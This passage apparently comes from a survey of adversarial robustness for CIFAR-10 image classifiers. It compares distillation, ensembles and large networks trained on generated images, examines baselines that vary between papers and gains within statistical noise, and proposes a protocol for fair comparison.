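The first two rows matter most for distillation. The best ResNet-18 student in Lee and Chung's tests reached 53.45% AA accuracy, and Huang and colleagues reported 54.23% for AdaAD. Both small networks in the table are more robust than these students, and the PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, is more than four points ahead. So generated images can improve a small network's robustness more than a robust teacher has without them. A student trained with both might do better still, but without that comparison, we don't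 know how much a teacher helps when training uses generated images, the setting with the best results.

An image generator is, strictly, another network, but it can produce the training images once, before training starts, for any number of classifiers to use. It adds no memory or computation to a training step, although using more images usually requires more steps.

When Lee and Chung consulted RobustBench in February 2026, the WRN-94-16 led the CIFAR-10 table. Its clean accuracy is 1.1 points below that of the undefended network on the leaderboard, although an undefended network of the same size, trained on the same images, would probably do better. Size alone doesn't explain these results. The two WRN-28-10s have the same number of weights, but the newer recipe adds 4.4 points of AA accuracy and 4.7 of clean accuracy. The WRN-82-8 is more robust than the WRN-70-16, although it has less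 than a third as many weights. The WRN-94-16, which comes from the same paper as the WRN-82-8, has 4.6 times as many weights and scores 2.1 points higher.

A single large network trained on enough data is far more robust than every ensemble and every distilled student, so any claim that several networks produce the most robust classifier should be judged against these large networks. They do not, however, replace a distilled student on a phone.

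### The same baseline in four papers

Most papers claim a gain over PGD-AT or TRADES, so the gain depends on how well those baselines were trained. Four recent papers report the following results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and AA accuracy second. The TRADES result from Wang and colleagues uses a weight of 1.

| Source | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Chung (SAAD) | 84.27 / 40.85 | 82.70 / 46.46 |
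| Waseda and colleagues (AR-AT) | 83.77 / 42.42 | 81.25 / 48.54 |
| Wang and colleagues (Generalist++) | 84.32 / 44.37 | 87.88 / 40.32 |
| Li, Liu and colleagues (CGARD) | 82.50 / 48.04 | 82.78 / 47.63 |

The AA accuracy of PGD-AT varies by 7.2 points. A new method that reaches 47% would beat PGD-AT by six points in the first paper and lose to it in the last. The order of the two baselines also changes, with TRADES 5.6 points ahead of PGD-AT in the first row and slightly behind it in the last.

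None of the four papers isolates the cause, but the choice of checkpoint probably explains much of the spread. PGD-AT lost 5.6 points between the best checkpoint and the last in Wu, Wang and Chen's runs, and 7.5 in Yu and colleagues'. The 48.04% in the CGARD paper appears to come from a best checkpoint, and Lee and Chung's 40.85% from a last one. TRADES overfits less, which would explain why its results vary by only 2.1 points when the one at a weight of 1 is left out.

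The training schedules differ too. Lee and Chung train for 200 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, which leaves a long time for robust overfitting to develop. Wang and colleagues train for 120 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.1, with a weight decay of 0.0035. Li, Liu and colleagues train their CGARD students for 300 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0002. Waseda and colleagues ran the baselines' published code with its default settings.

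Tuning can matter as much as the schedule. In the original Generalist paper, raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 6 added 7.9 points of AA accuracy. New methods can also be sensitive to tuning. AR-AT gives its matching term a weight of 30 for ResNet-18 and 100 for WRN-34-10. Using 30 for WRN-34-10 would lower that network's PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points. A baseline run with settings from another network or paper may be at a similar disadvantage.

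Weight averaging can change which method ranks higher. With the WRN-28-10 teacher and no averaging, AdaAD's student was 2.7 points more robust than RSLAD's. When Lee and Chung added averaging, RSLAD's student gained 6.0 points and AdaAD's gained 2.9, which put RSLAD 0.4 points ahead.

### How much to believe a gain of half a point

CGARD's claimed gains in AA accuracy over the best earlier method are between 0.44 and 0.72 points. PGD-AT baselines vary between papers by at least ten times as much, so nobody can confirm the gains by comparing CGARD's figures with results from other papers. This variation doesn't refute the gains, because Li, Liu and colleagues retrained every baseline themselves.

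Within one paper, results vary by chance mainly between training runs. In Lee and Chung's tests with three runs per method, the standard deviation of AA accuracy was 0.14 points for PGD-AT, 0.34 for RSLAD and 0.57 for TRADES. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.42, almost as much as CGARD's smallest gain. The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. If two networks disagree on 10% of the 10,000 images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

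On the other hand, CGARD leads in all four combinations of image set and student. Against a single equally good rival, it would do so by luck one time in sixteen. It had to beat the best of eight rivals, which makes luck a less likely explanation. CGARD therefore probably gives a small real gain in robustness, but the size of that gain is uncertain.

### Copied results, unequal training and misleading scores

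Many tables mix results that the authors reproduced with results they copied. Waseda and colleagues label which are which, so the effect of mixing them is visible. In their CIFAR-10 table for WRN-34-10, the reproduced PGD-AT network has 46.26% AA accuracy, and the copied result for adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is 54.04%, so AWP seems to add 7.8 points. In the original AWP paper, where both networks had the same training, it added 1.4.

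The same table ranks methods by the sum of their clean and AA accuracy. TRADES with AWP and random weight noise, which uses a single network, scores 143.20, while LBGAT, which uses two, scores 140.77. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT scores higher, at 96.79 against 94.91. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the single-network results are copied and the LBGAT results are reproduced.

The sum is twice the W-Robust score, so it can mislead in the same way. Which method ranks first can depend on the score. CGARD has the highest AA accuracy in all four of its comparisons, but AdaAD has a higher sum in three of them.

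Comparing robustness at equal clean accuracy avoids this problem. Linear interpolation between Waseda and colleagues' TRADES networks with AWP trained at 4/255 and at 5/255 gives about 52.0% AA accuracy at LBGAT's clean accuracy. LBGAT reaches 52.49%, so its second network appears to add about half a point here, not much more than the variation between its runs.

Tests with PGD alone are still common, and they can hide large differences even between single-network methods. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two such methods, SCORE and PART, had almost the same accuracy under twenty-step PGD (42.73% and 42.98%), but under AutoAttack SCORE fell to 32.70% and PART only to 41.22%.

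Training length is harder to equalise. By the illustrative count, 300 epochs of CGARD take 33 times the compute of 100 epochs of PGD-AT. But training PGD-AT for three times as many epochs may only make it overfit, so equal epochs aren't necessarily fair. A fair comparison should use each method's compute where it helps that method most, which for a single network might mean a larger model, more generated images or more tuning runs.

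### A protocol for a fair test

A test of whether a second network helps should change as little else as possible. The following steps would remove most of the problems above.

1. Use the same student, images and data augmentation for every method. If the teacher learned from generated images, let the single-network baseline train on them too, and report a second comparison in which no network uses them.
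2. Include at least one strong single-network baseline, such as TRADES or squeeze training with AWP and weight averaging. If the new method averages weights, every rival should do so.
3. Give each method the same number of tuning runs, and choose settings and checkpoints on images held out from training, never on the test set. Report both the best and the last checkpoint.
4. Train each method at several attack limits or loss weights, and compare robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy.
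5. Repeat the training often enough to detect the claimed gain. If runs vary by 0.5 points, eight runs per method give a standard error of 0.25 for the difference, so a gain of half a point is only just detectable.
6. Run the full AutoAttack, and also attack the student with adversarial examples made on its teacher, since an attacker can download a public teacher as easily as the researcher can.
7. Report hours and peak memory, with and without the teacher's training. Compare the student with a single network of the same size and, separately, with the best single network that the same total compute can train.
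8. Replace the second network with a cheaper source of the same signal, such as an averaged copy of the student or its own past predictions. Only the gain that remains over this control needs a separate network.

Teymourian and colleagues keep SORA's settings fixed across all experiments and run each rival with the single best configuration from its own paper. This tests how well a method works for someone who can't tune it, which is a reasonable aim for fast training. It doesn't show which method is best after tuning, so a paper should state which of the two it tests.

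The eight steps would take far more compute than a typical comparison, especially if the attack uses a large teacher. To reduce the compute, a smaller version could drop the slowest methods, use fewer attack limits and repeat runs only for the two or three closest competitors.

### Unequal robustness across classes

Fairness can also mean similar robustness across classes, and a network can be much more robust on some classes than on others. A robust accuracy of 50% could mean 50% on every class, or 80% on five classes and 20% on the other five. Wang and colleagues compared several methods class by class on CIFAR-10, and all of them had noticeably lower clean accuracy on birds, cats, deer and dogs than on the other classes. Generalist improved most on these four and stayed about level on easier classes such as cars, ships and trucks. The comparison didn't include PGD-AT, TRADES or any distilled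 student, and it measured robustness as the average over two kinds of attack, so it can't show whether a second network makes robustness at the usual limit more equal. Papers could report the worst class's robust accuracy beside the average, ideally over several runs, because CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class and a single class's accuracy has a standard error of up to 1.6 points.
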